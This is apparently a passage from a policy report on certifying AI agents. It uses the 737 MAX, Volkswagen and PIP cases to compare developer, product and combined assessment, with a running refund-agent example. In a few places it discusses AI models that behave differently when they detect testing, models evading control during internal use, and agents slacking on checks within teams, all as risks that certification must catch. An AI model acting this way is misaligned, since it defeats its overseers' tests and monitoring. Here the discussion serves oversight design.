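The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, with new software. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower the pilots. These are all runtime controls that can be tested.

Congress changed the rules for manufacturers the following month. The FAA must now approve each person who acts for it inside a large manufacturer, and managers who pressure those people can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems and run a safety management system. The FAA may not delegate certain findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

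Boeing's voluntary safety management system did not prevent the company's next serious failure. In January 2024, a panel came off an almost new 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing's workers had not refitted four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board judged the system inadequate. An inspector who looked behind the panel would have seen that the bolts were missing.

Boeing is an imperfect example of organisation-level assurance replacing product-level assurance, since its employees did examine the aircraft. The FAA mostly gave up the independence of that examination. That problem is very likely to recur in AI, where developers know far more about their systems than any certifier and the cheapest arrangement is to accept the developer's own tests. A certifier can reasonably do so for routine matters. But it should itself test any function that can spend money or override a person, and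 the developer should have to tell it directly when such a function becomes more powerful. If RefundDesk's limit rose from £100 to £417, the same proportional increase as in MCAS, a certifier still working from the old documents would be assessing a different product from the one in use.

### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Regulators approved Volkswagen's diesel cars based on a laboratory test in which a car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. The test was accurate and repeatable, and every manufacturer knew the pattern in advance.

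Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that it detected this from the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it reduced their effect, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

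In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that two Volkswagen diesels that had met the American emissions limit in a laboratory exceeded it on the road, the Jetta by 15 to 35 times and the Passat by 5 to 20 times. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had hired the researchers to measure diesel emissions in ordinary driving, not to investigate a manufacturer. They tested three cars with portable instruments, and the third, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, so the standard was achievable.

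Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions were to blame, and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found little improvement. The regulators then refused to approve the company's 2016 models until it explained the results, and in September 2015 it admitted the deception. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

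### Testing cars on the road

The EPA responded within days by telling manufacturers that it might test cars under any conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet. The EU has required new types of car to pass a test on public roads since September 2017. European officials had been preparing that test since 2011 because they already knew that diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. A European Parliament inquiry found that the Commission and national governments had known of this discrepancy since at least 2004 or 2005, but that nobody had looked for cheating software.

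Road test results vary with traffic, weather and the driver, so the EU set a higher limit for them than for laboratory tests. The laboratory limit for diesels was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. In road tests, new types could at first emit 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams, and from 2020 only 1.43 times as much, or 114. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check cars already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new registrations.

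A certifier of AI agents could adopt both ideas. Suppose RefundDesk wrongly decides 1 per cent of test claims. The certificate might allow an error rate of up to 1.5 per cent in a monthly sample of live claims, and require a new assessment if the rate went higher. The margin would need to reflect the size of the sample, or chance alone would repeatedly trigger new assessments.

The Volkswagen case is a good analogy for AI models that detect when they are being tested, but the AI problem is harder. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch deliberately, so an investigator could find it in the code or get someone to confess. A model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the developer intending it or knowing about it. An honest declaration from the developer would then be no protection, and measuring the model's behaviour in real use would matter even more.

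### Bad execution or the wrong level

A defender of single-level assessment could blame all of these failures on badly done work rather than on the level of assessment. The PIP case supports this argument well. Another ruling from May 2023, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541*, describes auditors who found serious, repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling. They played down these problems, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew closer to the company. More sceptical auditors with the same powers could have stopped the fraud in 2004.

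The argument is weaker for the other cases:

| Case | Could a better assessment of the same kind have found the problem? |
|---|---|
| PIP | Yes. The purchasing records contained the evidence |
| Pre-Cert | Probably not. How a company works cannot establish how accurately a particular device diagnoses patients |
| 737 MAX | Perhaps, if Boeing's unit had been independent enough to report what it knew |
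| Volkswagen | No. A more careful run of the same laboratory test would have given the same clean result |

Volkswagen is the clearest counterexample, but it is better evidence for measuring products in ordinary use than for auditing the company as well. Regulators found the problem with a better product test. An audit of Volkswagen's management might have found engineers who knew about the emissions-cheating software, or those engineers might have lied.

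Even in the PIP case, a better company audit would have meant looking beyond the quality system. The decisive check was to compare the company's purchases with its output, and the next step was to open an implant. An auditor who does both is already assessing the product. A well-executed company audit therefore differs less from a combined assessment than the defence suggests.

Schemes also have to work with ordinary auditors. TÜV Rheinland's auditors needed to suspect a client because of an omission in the client's records, even though that client was paying their employer. Some auditors would have done so, but requiring them to test one implant at every visit would have made the scheme depend much less on their suspicion.

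These cases cannot show how often single-level assessment fails. Three of them are famous because something went badly wrong, while a certified manufacturer that produces sound implants for twenty years does not become the subject of a court judgment over them. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would need to test a random sample of products from certified companies.

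## Choosing between developer, product and combined certification

Auditors could have exposed PIP's fraud by comparing its purchases with its output, but it took road tests of Volkswagen's cars to expose its fraud. People who argue for certifying AI developers, or for certifying products, usually have particular risks in mind, so a scheme designer should check whether those are the risks the scheme has to cover.

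### The case for assessing the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for focusing on the developer, though it covers regulation rather than certification, and only for frontier companies. Its rules would apply to any company whose annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a threshold, for example $1 billion, regardless of which models the company trains.

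Their main reason is that some serious risks do not come from any one model's behaviour. A foreign state could steal a secret training method. A developer could fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent this. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a skilled agent that knows nothing secret about biological weapons and a model that has that knowledge but little ability to act on it could both pass if tested separately.

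Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. Regulators can approve a pill itself because its maker rarely does anything after it leaves the factory that makes it riskier. They supervise the bank, rather than just its accounts, because a failure in the bank's processes can make a safe account risky overnight. Most AI services are more like bank accounts in this respect. For example, RefundDesk's developer could weaken the agent's instructions an hour after the agent passed a test.

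Focusing on the developer also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer that must report regularly on everything it trains or uses gains nothing by calling a major change a minor update. If strict rules applied only after a developer found a dangerous ability in a model, developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities.

The most serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the spending threshold. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in July 2026 that open-source models could have such abilities within 18 months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that frontier companies would still need special attention, but admit they have no very good answer for other companies.

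*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, could certify frontier developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This protection would give developers a much stronger reason to apply than a badge on a website does. But it would also make a carelessly issued certificate more harmful, because victims who had never heard of the certificate could lose their claim against the developer.

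### The case for assessing the deployment

In its 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC argues for assessing the deployed product with the data, tools, permissions and limits it will have in use. AIUC wants the board to state that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a bank or insurer has configured and controlled a particular AI system properly. AIUC declares in the submission that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance.

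This is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's view than it looks, because neither side would assess the model alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that safety is often "a property of the systems and processes in which a model is embedded", and they expect the frontier companies to build and control most of the systems that matter. That is plausible for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but the retailer controls RefundDesk's refund limit, and no audit of the model provider would reveal it.

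AIUC also accepts that assessing deployments is not enough. It recommends a second layer in which model providers disclose consistent information, give notice of changes and take part in shared assessments. It says neither layer can replace the other.

Schellman and Lenny Zeltser recommend a similar combination of existing certificates. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser tells buyers to check for both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, because either one alone gives an incomplete picture of a vendor's governance. This advice is sound when the vendor has many products. It matters less when the vendor has only one, since AIUC-1 already includes 15 requirements on accountability, and Schellman itself describes the overlap between the two standards as significant.

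Schellman, which sells AIUC-1 audits, suggests that companies with mature governance may be better off starting with ISO/IEC 42001, and those with mature technical safeguards with AIUC-1. Following this advice is probably the quickest way to a first certificate, but a buyer would often prefer the opposite order. If a developer has excellent procedures but has never let outsiders attack its agent, the buyer would learn more from such an attack than from a certificate for the procedures.

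### Whether it is too early to certify

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is more cautious, though it concerns the quality of assessors and deliberately leaves out the certification of AI products. The government considered certifying assurance methods, such as bias audits, and accrediting the firms that use them, but decided that the market was not yet mature enough to benefit fully from either. It chose to begin by developing an assurance profession with its own code of ethics and skills framework.

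One of its reasons applies equally to products. Best practice is still emerging, so a certificate can imply that experts agree when they do not. This is a good argument against certifying that an agent is "safe" or "trustworthy", but a much weaker one against certifying that RefundDesk cannot pay more than £100 without approval, because experts can test a payment limit without sharing a theory of AI safety.

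The market has developed since then, but mostly in certifying developers. The UK government thought that accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible option in the near term. UKAS, the national accreditation service, was already running a pilot for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001, with Schellman and TÜV UK in the first group and 12 more organisations applying. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a consortium is now working on the rest of the plan, with the computing institute BCS leading the work on the profession. Management-system standards were ready first, so a buyer may find it easier to get an accredited certificate for a developer than for its agent, whichever one the buyer needs.

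### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American body to test the most advanced models. Industry would fund it, technical experts would staff it, and it would answer to the US government. *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of press reports, adds that the body would encourage developers to secure their computers, vet key staff, publish technical details of their models and pay for safety research.

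Under this plan, the body tests the models but only encourages good practice at the company, which is almost the reverse of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want. A developer could pass every test and still have its model stolen. The tests might also do little for ordinary buyers. 葉 quotes an analyst who fears that a body led by the US government would favour intelligence and industrial policy over privacy, reliability and liability.

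*AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in October Hassabis, by then the company's chair, called for the right balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities. The nuclear comparison favours assessing both the developer and the product. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, nuclear regulation includes a licence for each site, continuous inspection, security clearances and formal training for operators, so it covers the plant and the people who run it.

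A certification scheme would still need to specify whether the certificate names a model or a company, how long it lasts, and who can withdraw it. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the July plan, calls the plan a good start but insufficient, and notes that it gives few details. Lawfare makes a similar complaint about proposals for a self-regulatory body in general, and argues that designing the body's governance carefully is the best protection against capture by the industry.

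### Where each risk arises

These positions are easier to compare if a scheme designer asks where each risk arises and what evidence would reveal it.

| Risk | Where it arises | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays false claims | The model, its instructions and the payment controls | Attacks on the product, and a sample of live claims |
| A customer sets limits outside the certified range | The customer's own account | The settings history of that deployment |
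| A new version goes out without approval | The developer's release process | Release records, compared with changes in the running product |
| Someone steals a model or sabotages its safeguards | The developer's security and staffing | Attempted break-ins, and checks on who has access |
| A model evades control during internal use | Training and the developer's own experiments | Internal transcripts and staged incidents |
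| Approved agents together exceed what anyone authorised | The customer's whole set of agents | A joint inventory and a joint test |
| One supplier's fault affects many companies at once | A shared model or platform | Exposure figures from all of those companies |

Ball and Ramakrishnan are right about theft, sabotage and internal use, because a product test provides almost no evidence about them. AIUC is right about false claims and altered limits. An assessor needs access to both the developer's records and the product to find unapproved releases. But a retailer that buys certified agents from certified developers could still be exposed to the last two risks.

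### Approved agents that add up to unapproved authority

Suppose the retailer runs six refund agents, one for each of its brands, each with RefundDesk's limits and volume of requests. A fault in the model they share makes them pay £100 on every request. Every alert works as certified, but no agent reaches its £80,000 alert for nearly six hours, and by then the retailer has paid about £480,000. The caps would eventually stop the payments at £600,000 for the day, a total no manager approved because managers approved the six £100,000 caps separately.

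A fairly simple remedy is for the payment service to keep one running total for all six agents, with its own alert and cap. But somebody has to notice that this total is needed, and each assessor examined only one of the agents.

Agents' powers can also combine in ways that a total does not show. Shops usually don't let one clerk both record a return and pay the refund, because a dishonest clerk could invent returns. Suppose one agent checks customers' photographs and records items as returned, and another refunds anything recorded as returned. Each does its job correctly in testing, but a customer with one convincing forgery can get a refund because the second agent never checks the photograph. An assessor would find this flaw by following a false claim through both agents.

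AIUC suggests measures that would help a company see its combined exposure. They include the number and type of financial actions its agents can start, the value and speed of those transactions, the outside parties the agents can reach, and the time staff need to detect and reverse a mistake. Only the retailer can compile this information for all its agents, so an assessor checking it must audit the retailer as well as its suppliers.

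AIUC would also count how many institutions or lines of business use the same model or platform. No single retailer can make that count for a whole industry, so a regulator or trade body would have to collect the figures. If it found that 300 retailers use agents built on one model, it could then ask what would happen if all 300 had to switch off their agents at once.

### Teams of agents

Agents may also behave worse in a group than alone, for example if each one leaves the checking to another. AIUC recommends testing interactions between agents before deployment and regularly afterwards.

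RefundDesk works with a fraud-scoring agent, and it might check claims less carefully when that agent has already scored them than when it works alone. A certifier should therefore test the team of agents that the retailer will use, and include some claims that the fraud-scoring agent has wrongly marked as safe. If the developer assigns one agent to check the others' work, the scope statement should name that agent, and removing it should count as a material change.

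Agents that work for different people could also cause problems together. Suppose shoppers' agents each reserve five delivery slots and cancel four at the last minute. Each agent would serve its owner well, so each might pass a product test. The retailer that runs the booking system is in the best position to prevent this, for example by letting each customer hold only one slot.

### Five questions for a scheme designer

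A scheme designer can choose what to assess by answering five questions in order. An answer can add an assessment but should not remove one that an earlier answer required.

1. How bad is the worst credible failure, and can anyone reverse it? If it could kill people, or seriously harm many who never chose to use the product, assess both the developer and the product. If the loss is limited and mostly recoverable, start with the product.
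2. Could serious harm occur before release, or while the developer uses the system itself? If so, audit the developer, including its internal use.
3. Who can change the limits, tools and permissions? If the customer can, assess the customer's deployment, or certify a range of settings and require the customer to prove that it stays within them.
4. How often does the product change? If most versions will reach users before an outsider tests them, audit how the developer approves releases and put the most important limits outside the model.
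5. How many products does the developer sell? If it sells one or two, examine its processes during the product assessment. If it sells many, audit those processes once and test the riskiest products individually.

Severity is the first question because a small company that rarely changes its product can still make one that kills people. A developer whose only product controls insulin pumps and changes once a year would need both the developer and product assessments, even though its answers to the last two questions suggest a light assessment.

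The developer's own process matters more when the product changes often. Most of RefundDesk's weekly edits reach customers between quarterly tests, so the safety of those edits depends on the developer's staff and on limits that the edits cannot alter.

The number of products a developer makes mainly affects how long assessment takes. If an assessor needs two days to review release approvals and incident handling in each product assessment, or ten days to review them once in a separate audit of the developer, the separate audit saves time from the sixth product onwards. The assessor still has to test each product, as the FDA learned from its Pre-Cert pilot.

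### Three schemes compared

The table applies these questions to a small vendor's refund agent, a frontier developer and a robotaxi operator. The intervals are suggestions, except where existing rules set them.

| | Small vendor's refund agent | Frontier developer | Robotaxi operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible failure | Capped losses, and customers wrongly refused | Harm on a very large scale | Deaths and injuries |
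| Who controls the configuration | Vendor and retailer | Developer, for internal use | Manufacturer and operator |
| What to assess | The deployed agent, with a short review of the vendor | The company, including internal use, and the safeguards on released models | The company and the vehicle |
| Main evidence | Attacks on the limits, sampled live claims, and the card processor's statement matched to the log | Incident logs, internal transcripts, staged incidents and attempts to get past monitoring | Management-system audit, safety case, tests chosen by the authority, and crash records |
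| How often | Tests every three months and after material changes; vendor review every year | Continuous access; public report every six months and after a serious incident | Company certificate every three years at most; serious events reported without delay; full safety data every year |
| Grounds for suspension | An unapproved payment above the limit that the vendor has not fixed; an unreported material change; refunds missing from the log | Refused access; a concealed incident; a known failure of containment left uncorrected | An uncorrected safety fault; a crash rate above the agreed benchmark; false or incomplete crash reports |

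Every column lists concealment or missing records as grounds for suspension, even if nobody has been harmed, because an assessor who cannot trust the records has no basis for continuing the certificate.

Suspending a certificate must also stop some activity. The retailer can withdraw RefundDesk's payment permission within minutes and send claims to its staff. A regulator can take robotaxis off the road, as California did with Cruise. The effect is less clear when a frontier developer loses a voluntary certificate, since it can go on training and using its models. A scheme for frontier developers should therefore state in advance which activities must stop, such as experiments that let large numbers of agents communicate, and the developer should accept this in a contract if no law requires it.

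The suspension rule for the refund agent needs some flexibility. If the agent wrongly makes a single £105 payment and the vendor finds the cause the same day, suspending the certificate would help nobody. The certifier could allow a short, fixed time for repair while the retailer sends every refund to a clerk.

### What certification costs small firms

Certification is expensive partly because it takes time. The UK government cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products and systems. Certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. A developer that edits its agent every week would make 26 to 52 changes while waiting for certification. AIUC-1 certification typically takes four to eight weeks, which is much more practical.

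Small firms also pay more in proportion to their size. In Sensiba's table of audit lengths for ISO/IEC 42001, an AI developer with five people in scope needs 3.5 auditor days, and one with 150 people needs nine. The small firm therefore needs 0.7 days per person, nearly 12 times the large firm's 0.06. At an assumed fee of £1,500 a day, the initial audit would cost about £1,050 per person at the small firm and £90 at the large one. Both firms would also have to spend staff time preparing records and correcting faults.

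Legislators often deal with this by exempting small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would exempt start-ups from rules meant for frontier developers, which makes sense for the risks they discuss. But the threshold would be a poor model for certifying agents, because a five-person company can sell an agent that moves millions of pounds. A scheme for agents should base its requirements on what the agent can do.

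Sharing assessments would probably save more time than exemptions would. If 20 retailers each spent ten days assessing RefundDesk, they would spend 200 days in total and ask the vendor the same questions 20 times. One shared assessment of 15 days, plus a day at each retailer to check its settings and staff approvals, would take 35 days in total. The retailers would have to agree on the tests and share the results with each other's assessors. This may be difficult for competitors, although a trade body could arrange it.

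A small vendor can also reduce the cost by limiting what its agent can do. A version of RefundDesk that only drafts refunds for a clerk to check and pay needs far fewer payment tests than one that issues them itself. The vendor could sell the drafting version first, then pay for the fuller assessment when enough retailers want refunds issued without a clerk.
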